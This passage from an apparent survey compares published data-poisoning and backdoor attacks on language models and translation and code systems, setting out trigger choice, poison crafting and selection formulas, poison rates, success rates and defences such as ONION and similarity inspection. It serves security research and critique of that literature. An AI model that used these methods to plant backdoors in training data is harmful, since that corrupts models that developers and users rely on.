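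The third defence requires the developer to have already noticed the misclassified sentences about the film. The developer compares RoBERTa's final vector for the start-of-text token in each training example with the vectors for those sentences, then inspects the closest examples first. This method found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after the developer had inspected 1,555 examples, about 22% of the data. It generally worked better than perplexity, but finding the last few poisoned examples meant inspecting up to half of the data.

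Wallace and colleagues conclude that similarity between the poisoned sentences and sentences with the trigger can't be the only reason the attack succeeds. If the model represented the two almost identically, it would have to give both the same label. But the same vectors show that, before poisoning, many poisoned examples were further from the trigger sentences than ordinary training examples were.

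### The price of second-order gradients

Huang and colleagues counted 5,760 forward and backward passes for each poisoned image in their attack. This is two simulated steps, doubled because the attacker has to differentiate through them, multiplied by 60 rounds of improvement and 24 stand-in models. Crafting 500 images took about six GPU-hours. But their network had only six layers, and the computation per pass rises steeply with model size.

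Wallace and colleagues give no such total. They say they tested few trigger phrases because each one required training dozens of models from scratch. That training was for evaluating the attack, so an attacker could largely avoid it, but would still have to train the stand-ins and carry out the search.

These experiments predate modern chatbots, but researchers have since used gradients to craft poison for pretraining. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner plants a backdoor whose trigger is a long string of random tokens and whose payload is up to ten random tokens. Neither appears in the training data. Instead, as with Wallace and colleagues' concealed poison, the owner searches for text whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the trigger and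 payload. Bouaziz and colleagues measure this agreement directly, as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. During the search, each position in the text holds a weighted blend of tokens, which can change gradually, and the owner draws actual tokens from the blend at the end.

They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, they calculated a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that an unpoisoned model would match the payloads as well. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the backdoor, but it isn't an attack success rate. A payload token counts as a match if it is among the model's top few predictions, for example the top 20 out of 49,136. An unpoisoned model would match each token with a probability of about 0.04%, so even four matches in 20 tokens would have a probability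 of around 10⁻¹⁰, though a model that matched so few would hardly ever write the payload.

Bouaziz and colleagues found the same trade-off between strength and concealment as Wallace and colleagues. Placing the trigger and payload in the training data as plain text was the most effective method, and it required no gradients. The optimised poison was meant to be hidden, but a standard text-quality classifier rated every example as low quality. The method also takes substantial resources, since the attacker needs a clean model trained in a similar way to the victim's, and the experiments took 2,000 GPU-hours in total.

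A newer attack called Infusion uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, to select and alter existing examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), it changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models faded with longer training. Gradient-crafted poison therefore remains much less proven on large generators than poison that simply contains the trigger.

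### Choosing examples with a score

In 2023, Wan and colleagues, including Wallace, wanted to poison instruction-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters on many tasks at once. They considered the second-order gradients used in Wallace and colleagues' earlier method computationally intractable at that scale, so they selected poison examples from existing texts instead of searching for new wording.

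The attacker first picks a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", and collects texts from public datasets. A program replaces the names in these texts with the trigger. The attacker then scores every text and submits the highest-scoring ones as poison, and this selection is the only optimisation involved.

The score comes from a thought experiment about a very simple classifier, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results. Call the sum s. The classifier's probability for "positive" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs and w_T is its weight, then training on the text with the label "positive" produces the gradient

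∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ)

The attacker wants this gradient to be as negative as possible, because gradient descent then raises the trigger's weight the most. A text that mentions the trigger once and has s = 2, which the classifier already labels positive, gives −0.12. A text that mentions it three times and has s = −2 gives −2.64, about 22 times as much. The best poison example therefore repeats the trigger and has a positive label, but is text that the model would classify as negative.

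Wan and colleagues never train this simple classifier. They use the formula to decide what to look for, and estimate how positive a text looks with an instruction-tuned language model:

score(x) = Norm(count of the trigger in x) − Norm(p(positive | x))

Norm rescales each quantity so that its lowest value in the collection becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A text with the most mentions of the trigger and a rescaled probability of 0.2 scores 0.8, and one with the fewest mentions and a rescaled probability of 0.9 scores −0.9.

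For dirty-label poison, this method selects strongly negative texts, which the attacker labels "positive". For clean-label poison, the attacker considers only texts already labelled "positive". Many of the top candidates were mistakes in the original dataset, and Wan and colleagues removed these by hand. The remaining candidates were mostly lukewarm reviews that a person would still call positive.

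To select the poison, the attacker needs the output probabilities of a stand-in model, which Wan and colleagues trained for the purpose, but not the victim's weights or any neural network's gradients. Scoring 10,000 candidate texts takes 10,000 forward passes, one per text. Huang and colleagues needed more passes than that for two images, although a pass through a language model with billions of parameters takes far more computation than one through a six-layer image network.

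### Results on tasks without poison

Wan and colleagues attacked Tk-Instruct, a version of the encoder-decoder model T5 instruction-tuned on a large public collection of tasks. In the first experiment, they trained it on ten datasets for sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, five of which they poisoned. They tested it on 13 other classification datasets, adding the trigger to negative texts. With 100 dirty-label examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With enough poison, the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter models both had average misclassification rates of nearly 100%. The poisoning did not affect performance on inputs without the trigger.

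Clean-label poison was weaker, with misclassification rates of 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Several other trigger phrases, including "this talentless actor", worked about as well as "James Bond". The attack also worked in reverse, with a rate of 81% when the aim was to make "James Bond" trigger negative predictions.

The 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data, since each of the ten datasets supplied about 500 examples. In Wallace and colleagues' attack on RoBERTa, the share was 0.07%. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the attack works when poisoned examples are a tiny part of a much larger pool, which is the situation Wan and colleagues assume.

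The score also mattered less than its derivation suggests. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen poison caused more misclassification on the sentiment datasets than scored poison did (83.8% against 69.2%). On the toxicity datasets, the rate was 37.7% for random poison and 70.7% for scored poison. Averaged over all 13 datasets, the rates were about 52% for random poison and 70% for scored poison. The score mainly helped the backdoor spread to less similar tasks, and an attacker interested only in film reviews would have done better without it.

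Although these models generate text, the first experiment required them only to write a label. In the second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to disrupt every kind of task, including summarisation and question answering. They poisoned some of 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others. They tried two kinds of poisoned answer, a random word and the trigger phrase itself. Repeating the trigger worked better, lowering scores on triggered inputs by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 for random words. An unpoisoned model also lost about eight points on these inputs, because changing the names in a text can make the reference answer wrong.

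Spreading the poison over many tasks was essential. When all 756 poisoned examples came from two tasks, scores fell by only 10.6 points. When the same number of examples was spread over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs, and with 36 tasks it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0. The number of examples per task mattered less, since five per task were almost as effective as 20.

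But the attacker gained little control over what the model wrote. Wan and colleagues had trained it to repeat the trigger, but on new tasks it mostly failed to do so and often produced a single character or nothing. Its answers to triggered inputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to make a product unusable, but it falls well short of making the model output a chosen message.

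### Opposite results for larger models

In their abstract, Wan and colleagues warn that larger models are increasingly vulnerable to poisoning. Their first experiment supports this. With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. The rate changed little at 11 billion parameters, but it was already close to 100% and had almost no room to rise. With clean-label poison, the smallest model's rate was 24.8%, less than half the 55.6% in the main clean-label test.

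The second experiment found the opposite trend, with scores on triggered inputs falling by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter one. The abstract's warning therefore applies to attacks that change a label, but not to those that disrupt arbitrary tasks.

Training time may explain part of the first trend. Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same misclassification rate, and that more training made the attack stronger at every size they examined. If all the models train for ten epochs, the larger ones learn the backdoor more thoroughly, but the smaller ones might catch up with more training. Bouaziz and colleagues also found larger models easier to poison, but they trained their largest model on twice as many tokens as the smaller ones.

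### Did Wan and colleagues need gradients?

Wan and colleagues choose the trigger by hand without optimising it, so Xu and colleagues were wrong to say that this attack requires gradients for computationally intensive trigger optimisation. Wan and colleagues use the outputs of a stand-in model to select poisoned examples. The only gradient in the method is that of the simple classifier in their thought experiment, which they use to justify the score. The stand-in is trained by gradient descent, like any neural network, but if that counted, no attack that uses a language model to prepare its poison would be gradient-free.

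The description "costly" is harder to judge. Training a stand-in model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute, but Wan and colleagues devised the score to avoid the heavy computation of second-order gradients, and randomly chosen examples still produced a working backdoor without a stand-in.

The wording of Wan and colleagues' paper may have caused the misunderstanding. They write in the abstract that they "optimize their inputs and outputs", and in the introduction that they look for inputs with "high gradient magnitudes". A reader who stopped there could easily expect a gradient-based search and miss the word "gradient-free" in the method section.

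Xu and colleagues may also have confused Wan and colleagues' attack with earlier work by Wallace. Their description would better fit Wallace's 2019 attack, which uses gradients to search for a trigger but does not change the training data. They also cite the poisoning attack on RoBERTa as an example of "adversarially optimized triggers", although its triggers were ordinary phrases and the search optimised the poison. Other researchers have combined a learned trigger with poisoning, usually by also taking control of the training process.

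## Which attacks learned the trigger or needed control of training?

Xu and colleagues' phrase about gradients and "costly trigger optimization" best fits an attack that appeared a year later. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to search for a trigger word. Two earlier attacks on generators, from 2020 and 2021, used hand-picked triggers but took extra work in other ways. In one, the attacker trains a separate model to write sentences around the trigger words, and in the other, the attacker trains the victim model with a second loss. The main version of each attack needs control of the training, though each also has a version that only poisons data. All the models in these experiments date from before 2025.

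### Natural sentences around chosen words

In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of a pretrained model for others to fine-tune. They attacked BERT and XLNet on comment classification and question answering, and GPT-2 on text completion, where the payload was toxic language in the continuation.

The trigger is either an ordinary noun, such as "Alice", or a pair of words that must both appear, such as "frozen" and "forest". Requiring a pair makes accidental activation less likely, but the model has to learn not to respond to one word alone. At first, about 20% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic when the prompt contained only one word of the pair. This fell to about 1% after Zhang and colleagues added clean training examples containing only one of the two words.

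The attacker hides the trigger words in a new sentence that fits the surrounding text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it has no direct way to plan a sentence around a word that must come later. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2 on 2 million pairs of adjacent sentences from web pages. This copy learned to write one sentence of each pair when given the other sentence and a few words from the missing one.

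The attacker then trains the model that the victim will download, using data of which 2.5% is poisoned. Let g_c be the average gradient on clean examples, g_t the average gradient on triggered examples and λ the learning rate. Each training step changes the weights θ to

θ − λ(g_c + 4g_t)

Ordinary training on the same data would give the two gradients weights of 0.975 and 0.025. Relative to the clean examples, the triggered ones therefore have about 156 times as much influence under the new rule as they would in ordinary training, so the 2.5% poison rate greatly understates the poison's effect. An attacker must control training to use this rule, but not to use the generated sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the victim fine-tunes a clean GPT-2 on poisoned data in the ordinary way.

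The table shows the share of triggered prompts that GPT-2 continued with toxic language after the victim fine-tuned all the model's weights. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues inserted the trigger words at random positions instead of writing sentences around them.

| Trigger | Published model, generated sentences | Published model, words inserted at random | Poisoned data only, generated sentences |
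|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 73.7% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Noun and verb | 78.8% | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| Noun and adjective | 79.8% | 69.9% | 73.0% |

Control of training added between 7 and 14 percentage points. The real effect was probably larger, because the backdoor in the published model had to survive fine-tuning on clean text, whereas the data-only poison was part of the last stage of training. The published model also wrote toxic text on at most 0.5% of clean prompts, compared with about 5% for the data-only version.

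The generated sentences helped most when the trigger was a single noun, and the same was true of BERT. When the aim was to pass toxic comments off as harmless, single-noun triggers succeeded 98.5% of the time in generated sentences and 71.0% of the time as randomly inserted words. For pairs of words, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other. Generated sentences may have helped more with single nouns because the model learned to recognise the generator's style as well as the noun. For pairs, the same generator also wrote clean examples containing only one of the two words, so its style alone could not identify a poisoned example. Single-noun triggers had no such clean examples. Because the test sentences also came from the generator, the results don't show how often the backdoor would activate when a user happens to write "Alice".

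Random insertion is also a weak baseline for attack success, because one or two scattered words give the model less to recognise than a whole sentence. A fixed, hand-written sentence, like the one Dai and colleagues used against classifiers, would have been a stronger baseline and taken no extra effort.

Jiang and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues' attack for its "heavy compute cost" and say that methods of this kind train an external model from scratch. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, and an attacker could reuse the fine-tuned model for other trigger words. Zhang and colleagues don't report their hardware or training time, so the amount of compute required is unknown.

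### A second loss for slanted text

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, wanted a model to write accurate summaries and to make them positive whenever an article mentions a chosen name. Training it on positive summaries would have required someone to write thousands of them, so they used a sentiment classifier to train the model instead. An attacker can now ask a chatbot to write such training examples, as the virtual-prompt attack did with GPT-4.

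The classifier's input is text, and choosing words from the summariser's probabilities interrupts the gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid this by giving the classifier a weighted average of word embeddings at each position. If the summariser gives "strong" a probability of 0.7 and "weak" 0.3, the classifier receives

0.7e_strong + 0.3e_weak

A small increase in the probability of "strong" now changes the classifier's score slightly, so the attacker can compute how to adjust the summariser's weights while keeping the classifier's fixed.

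Let x be an article and y its correct summary. The attacker makes copies of both, x̃ and ỹ, in which the trigger replaces another name. If z is the slant the attacker wants and z̄ the opposite slant, the full loss is

αL_main(x, y) + (1 − α)L_slant(x̃, z) + (1/c)[αL_main(x̃, ỹ) + (1 − α)L_slant(x, z̄)]

L_main measures errors in the summary, and L_slant is low when the classifier detects the requested sentiment. The constants α and c balance the terms. The first two terms train the model to summarise ordinary articles accurately and to slant its summaries of triggered ones. The terms in square brackets keep the triggered summaries accurate and stop the slant from spreading to other articles. Without them, the classifier rated at least 99.5% of the triggered summaries as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score was below 2 out of 100, which means they no longer summarised the articles.

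A poison rate means little in this version, because the attacker makes a triggered copy of each training example and controls how much it counts. The triggers were names and other words chosen by hand, and the main results were:

| Task and model | Target sentiment, unpoisoned model | Target sentiment, poisoned model with trigger | Change in quality with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, BART | 41.2% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 from 41.7 to 40.2 |
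| Text continuation, GPT-2 | 48.3% | 94.4% | Perplexity from 26.3 to 29.4 |
| German-English translation, Marian | 31.2% | 53.6% | BLEU from 39.4 to 32.1 |
| Russian-English translation, Marian | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU from 29.7 to 25.2 |

BART and Marian are encoder-decoder models. Translation lost the most quality, partly because changing one word of a short text can change its meaning. The share of positive summaries also varied across 15 triggers, from 49.6% for "David Attenborough" to 70.7% for "Mozilla", although both names were rare in the training data. An attacker who wants to promote a particular person can't switch to a name that works better.

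These percentages may overstate how slanted the text would seem to a reader. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured success with the same classifier they had used in training, so the model could learn to produce whatever raised that classifier's score. In their published GPT-2 examples, the word "fantastic" appears repeatedly, sometimes where it makes little sense. They did not ask people to judge the slant, but they recommend user studies as future work.

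They tested four versions of the attack on summaries, with different levels of control:

| What the attacker supplies | Does the attacker control the loss? | What the victim does | Positive summaries with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished summariser | Yes | Uses it unchanged | 65.3% |
| A finished summariser | Yes | Fine-tunes it on clean data | 44.8% |
| A pretrained model | Yes, before the victim fine-tunes | Fine-tunes it to summarise | 47.6% |
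| Training examples | Only for the attacker's own model | Trains a clean model on them | 53.7% |

In the data-only version, the attacker trains a slanted summariser, then has it summarise articles that contain the trigger. A filter removes summaries that are not positive enough or are too different from the correct summary. This produced 79,960 examples, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added to the original 204,045, for a poison rate of 28%. The shift in sentiment was about half as large as with direct control of the loss. But poisoning the data was more effective than publishing a poisoned model if the victim did any further training. An attacker would struggle to place that many examples in someone else's dataset and could more easily publish the whole dataset.

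The study tests no other attack, so it doesn't show whether the second loss produces better slanted summaries than a method that needs less compute. The experiments needed only modest compute, though. Each ran on one graphics card with 12 or 24 GB of memory, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov aimed to keep each run under 24 hours.

### A gradient search for the trigger

Qiang and colleagues wanted an instruction-tuned model to give a predetermined response, such as "positive" for any film review, when one extra word appears at the end of the input. The attacker searches for the word, then adds it to some of the instruction-tuning examples. The victim trains the model in the ordinary way.

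The search looks for the trigger δ that minimises the total loss

Σ L(M(I; xᵢ + δ), y_T)

I is the instruction, xᵢ is an input, M is the model and y_T is the response the attacker wants. Summing over a batch of inputs favours a word that works on all of them. As in Wallace and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens, then runs the model with a sample of them to find the best. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, Qiang and colleagues do not simulate training. Their search finds a word that already pushes the model towards the target response, and they rely on the poisoned examples to strengthen the effect.

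The attacker needs the victim model's loss values and gradients for this search. Qiang and colleagues call this "grey-box" access, but someone who only contributes to a dataset would not normally have it. They also describe their poison as clean-label, meaning that they leave the labels unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their attack on maths questions, because training on correct answers can't teach a model to give a fixed wrong one.

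Qiang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 and Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, by poisoning 40 of 4,000 training examples (1%). They compared the learned trigger word with the rare string "cf" and with a word that ChatGPT suggested. The table gives accuracy on triggered inputs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sentiment columns cover only negative sentences from SST-2, which the attacker wants the model to label positive. The topic columns cover requests to a voice assistant, which the model sorts into 18 domains.

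| Model | Sentiment, "cf" | Sentiment, ChatGPT's word | Sentiment, learned word | Topic, "cf" | Topic, ChatGPT's word | Topic, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% | 38.6% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| Flan-T5-3B | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 22.0% |

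Qiang and colleagues write that their attack caused the largest drops in performance, but this isn't true of their own results for Llama 2. On the 7-billion-parameter model, "cf" was a stronger trigger for sentiment than their learned word, and ChatGPT's word was slightly stronger for topics on both sizes. The learned word clearly succeeded on Flan-T5, where "cf" and ChatGPT's word both failed almost completely.

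It is less clear that the search was necessary for Flan-T5. Unpoisoned models have an accuracy of about 95% on the negative sentences, but Qiang and colleagues don't report their accuracy when the learned word is added. Since the search selects words that already mislead the model, some of the effect may not come from the poison. They also compare the triggers only at 40 poisoned examples. With more, "cf" might have worked as well, since T5-small learned a single rare word perfectly from nearly 1,900 poisoned bills in Jiang and colleagues' test with full fine-tuning. The small number of examples also put the sentence-structure attack at a disadvantage, since the earlier tests on BERT used far higher poison rates.

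Qiang and colleagues' main measure, the relative drop in accuracy, also counts mistakes that the attacker doesn't want. If Flan-T5-11B called every SST-2 sentence positive, as the attacker wants, its average accuracy over the two classes would be 50%, a relative drop of 48.5%. The reported drop is larger, at 54.6%, because the trigger also made the model misjudge positive sentences, on which its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 80.6%.

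The only evidence on free text comes from maths problems, for which the two Llama models had to write out a solution. Qiang and colleagues report a much higher attack success rate for the learned word than for the style attack, the sentence-structure attack or ChatGPT's word. They don't mention "cf", the strongest competing trigger on Llama-2-7B's sentiment task, when discussing this result.

They also misdescribe earlier work much as Xu and colleagues do, writing that Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find triggers and that Wan and colleagues searched large collections of text for them.

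### What the extra cost bought

The table adds Wallace and colleagues' concealed poison and Wan and colleagues' scored poison for comparison.

| Attack | Victim's weights | Stand-in model | Outside text generator | Control of the training loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, published model | The attacker supplies them | No | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Yes | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, poisoned data | No | No | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | No | Not reported |
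| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, published model | The attacker supplies them | No, but a fixed classifier | No | Yes | One GPU, with a target of under 24 hours |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, poisoned data | No | A slanted summariser | The same summariser | Only for the attacker's own model | The same, plus writing the summaries |
| Qiang and colleagues | Gradients and loss values | A smaller model of the same family can replace the victim | No | No | One 24 GB GPU for fine-tuning; search time not reported |
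| Wallace and colleagues | No | Several models with the victim's architecture | No | No | About 1,000 simulated training steps per pass over a 20-token sentence |
| Wan and colleagues | No | One instruction-tuned model | No | No | One run of the model per candidate text |

Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence that their triggers read naturally. People rated the fluency of sentences from 1 to 5, giving the generator's sentences an average of 3.84, real sentences 3.77, and real sentences with random changes 2.81. The raters may have been too lenient, since one published trigger sentence describes frozen light falling over a forest. Jiang and colleagues got natural wording simply by copying sentences about Mars, but they used the same trigger in every poisoned example, and it had nothing to do with the surrounding text. The generator's advantage is that each sentence is different and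 fits its context.

Placing the trigger in generated sentences also made it harder to recover from the poisoned GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues searched for words that cause toxic output, and made the search easier by assuming the defender knew the payload. The search found three of the four single-noun triggers when the attacker had inserted them at random, and none when the attacker had used generated sentences. Four triggers are a small sample, but the search also found no triggers in the generated sentences when the triggers were word pairs.

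Qiang and colleagues call their learned trigger words "imperceptible" because adding one hardly raises a text's perplexity. But ONION, a filter that deletes out-of-place words, raised the poisoned Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the topic task from 16.5% to 92.2%. The filter worked less well on the sentiment task for three of the four models. So learned triggers are not reliably harder to remove than rare words.

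Only Qiang and colleagues offer evidence that extra work can reduce the number of poisoned examples, and only for Flan-T5. Zhang and colleagues used the same 2.5% poison rate with and without the generator. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's data-only attack used far more poison than most attacks.

The learned trigger also transferred between models. Qiang and colleagues found it using Llama-2-7B and applied it unchanged to Llama-2-13B, where it worked better for sentiment than on the original model. An attacker could run the search on a small public model instead of the victim's. They claim this only for models in the same family, so the attacker would still have to know which family the victim uses. A hand-chosen trigger needs no such knowledge, and simple attacks that use one have reached similar success rates on other generators.

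## Can a generator be poisoned without gradients?

Training a generator always takes gradients, but an attacker may not have to compute any to prepare the poison. Wallace and colleagues had evidence of this in 2020, when hand-written examples poisoned both their language model and their translation system. These results are easy to overlook because the team presented them as a comparison for its gradient-based attack. In the same year, two other groups studied data poisoning of systems that write code or translations.

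### Code and translation in 2020

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked programs that suggest code as a developer types. The payload was an insecure suggestion, and the trigger was the surrounding code. They planted the backdoor either by adding a few crafted files to the training corpus or by fine-tuning a trained program on those files. In the first method, the attacker places the files in public code repositories, where the makers of such programs get their training data, and the victim does the training. The attack could also target one repository or developer, whose files then received the insecure suggestion much more often than other people's.

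The translation study by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), a different group from the Xu and colleagues who attacked instruction-tuned models three years later, gives a clearer answer about gradients. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, the attacker doesn't know the system's architecture, weights or training method and can't edit its training data directly. But the attacker can publish web pages in two languages, and developers of translation systems collect such pages and extract matching sentences from them.

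The attacker picks a phrase and a wrong translation for it. In one experiment, the goal was to make the model translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". In another, it was to turn "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants". Each poisoned example was a real pair of sentences with the right translation of the phrase replaced by the wrong one. Making these examples requires no search, stand-in model or gradients.

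Xu, Wang and colleagues tested whether poisoned sentence pairs could get into a training set by inserting them into copies of German and English news pages. They ran the pages through Bitextor, a program that extracts matching sentences and had helped build one of the largest public translation datasets. Under a strict quality setting, Bitextor accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of correctly translated ones. The test assumes the pages are already in a web archive, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to get them there.

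Xu, Wang and colleagues trained the first victim model from scratch on about 197,000 sentence pairs from recorded talks, after removing every correct translation of the phrases. With 32 poisoned pairs (0.016% of the data), the model produced the attacker's exact mistranslation in at least 65% of the test sentences. When the data included 16 correct translations of "immigrants", the attack needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach an 80% success rate as it did with none.

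In the largest test, a copy of the system that won a 2019 translation competition was trained on 29.6 million sentence pairs, which already contained 6,356 correct translations of "immigrants".

| Poisoned pairs | Share of the data | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% |

General translation quality hardly changed, with BLEU scores between 40.4 and 40.8, compared with 40.7 for the unpoisoned system.

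The number of correct translations competing with the poison explains the attack's success better than the size of the dataset does. About 0.015% poisoned data was enough for a high ASR in both experiments, but the small dataset contained no correct translations of the phrases, while the large one contained thousands. When Xu, Wang and colleagues added 1,024 correct translations of "help refugees" to the small dataset, the ASR rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs, or 0.26% to 0.52% of the data. The share of poisoned data alone therefore doesn't determine success. The ratio of poisoned to correct pairs doesn't fully explain it either, because 1,024 poisoned pairs against 1,024 correct ones succeeded more often than 16 against 16.

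The ASR also depended on which stage of training was poisoned. When the poison was only in the first round and the developer then fine-tuned on clean data, the average ASR was at most 3%. Putting 32 poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data of the finished competition system gave an ASR of nearly 80%.

Gradient-free poisoning of generators therefore predates 2023 by more than two years. Xu and colleagues cite neither of these studies when they contrast their gradient-free method with earlier work. They also misdescribe what Wallace and colleagues did, as an earlier paper by Xu, Wang and colleagues had. The earlier paper says that Wallace's attack needs the victim model's parameters, but Wallace and colleagues crafted their poison on stand-in models.

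### Putting the trigger in the instruction

In 2023, Xu and colleagues introduced a new place for the trigger, the instruction. Their attacker changes only the instruction in examples that already have the target label, so the poison is clean-label: the label and the text to be classified stay the same.

For film reviews, for example, the usual instruction asks whether the review is positive. The attacker replaces this question with a differently worded request for an opinion in a few examples, all of them positive reviews. The model learns to give the positive answer whenever it sees the new wording, even for negative reviews.

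The new instruction should suit the task but differ clearly from the usual one. Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT wrongly labelled examples and asked what instruction might have produced them. They call ChatGPT's answer an induced instruction. The attacker can get one without access to the victim model.

They tested the attack on four classification datasets: SST-2 film reviews, forum posts that may contain hate speech, tweets sorted by emotion, and TREC questions sorted by type. They poisoned 1% of the training examples, or 32 to 77 per dataset. The table shows the average ASR over the four datasets for FLAN-T5.

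| Trigger | Where it goes | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | In the text | 17.1% |
| Biblical style | In the text | 17.3% |
| A fixed sentence about a film | In the text | 21.2% |
| Sentence structure | In the text | 45.9% |
| Words linked to the target label (BITE) | In the text | 46.0% |
| A synonym for one word | In the instruction | 12.4% |
| The rare word "cf" | In the instruction | 21.9% |
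| The same fixed sentence | In the instruction | 35.6% |
| A word that means the target label | In the instruction | 61.3% |
| The same fixed sentence | Replaces the instruction | 65.6% |
| An unrelated question | Replaces the instruction | 80.4% |
| Sentence structure | Rewrites the instruction | 85.8% |
| Biblical style | Rewrites the instruction | 88.1% |
| Induced instruction | Replaces the instruction | 95.4% |

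Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's in every case. On average, attacks that replaced or rewrote the whole instruction did better than attacks on the text, but not all attacks that changed only part of the instruction did. Swapping in a synonym was the least successful attack. These results only partly support Xu and colleagues' claim that attacks on the instruction consistently do better than attacks on the text.

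The fixed sentence allows the fairest comparison because Xu and colleagues tried it in three places. Moving it from the text into the instruction raised the average ASR by 14 percentage points, and deleting the rest of the instruction raised it by another 30. They attribute the success of their attacks to instruction-tuned models attending more to instructions than to the text. But the larger gain came from deleting the original instruction, which leaves the model with fewer cues for classifying the text. This could also be why an unrelated question about applying for a PhD worked so well.

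The paper doesn't report how often an unpoisoned model gives the target label when the usual instruction is missing. Some of the successes may therefore be ordinary mistakes caused by the missing instruction. On the hate-speech dataset, three weak triggers (rare words in the text, "cf" in the instruction and the synonym) all had an ASR of about 35%, which looks more like a normal error rate than the effect of three different backdoors.

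The position of the trigger also limits who can use the backdoor. In a product that sorts reviews, the developer usually writes the instruction and customers supply only the reviews. A customer could activate a backdoor triggered by a rare word, but not one triggered by the instruction itself. Instruction triggers are better suited to chatbots, where users write their own instructions.

### The same attacks on BERT

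BERT classifiers don't receive instructions, so the attack with the highest ASR has no equivalent for them. But Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) had already published BERT results for three of the attacks on the text in *BITE*. They used the same four datasets with the same number of training examples, clean labels and a poison rate of 1%.

BITE is also the name of the attack that Gupta and colleagues introduced. Instead of a single trigger, it uses many ordinary words, and adds them to training examples with the target label until their presence predicts that label. It measures how strongly a word w predicts the label with a z-score:

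z(w) = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of training examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the target label, and p₀ is the share of all training examples with that label. If half of all reviews are positive and a word occurs in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, its z-score is (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 100) = 6. At each step, the attack chooses the word that can reach the highest score and uses a second language model to find where that word would sound natural.

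This method optimises over word counts, so it doesn't need the victim's gradients. Poisoning 69 film reviews took 12 minutes on one graphics card. With 5% of the reviews poisoned, the trigger set contained 6,390 words, led by adverbs such as "also" and "perhaps". Most of the words score so low that the attacker rarely needs them.

The table compares the ASR on the large version of BERT with that on FLAN-T5.

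| Dataset | Biblical style: BERT | Biblical style: FLAN-T5 | Sentence structure: BERT | Sentence structure: FLAN-T5 | BITE: BERT | BITE: FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.3% | 12.3% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| Hate speech | 60.9% | 42.6% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Tweets | 18.3% | 13.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% | 46.6% | 45.5% |
| Questions | 13.4% | 0.5% | 33.5% | 58.7% | 53.8% | 13.6% |
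| Average | 27.2% | 17.3% | 40.9% | 45.9% | 58.7% | 46.0% |

For film reviews and tweets, the two models differed by less than eight percentage points on every attack. Some gaps were larger on the questions dataset, but they didn't consistently favour either model. BITE did 40 points better on BERT, and the structure attack did 25 points better on FLAN-T5. The FLAN-T5 results on this dataset also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 points for BITE and 15 for the structure attack.

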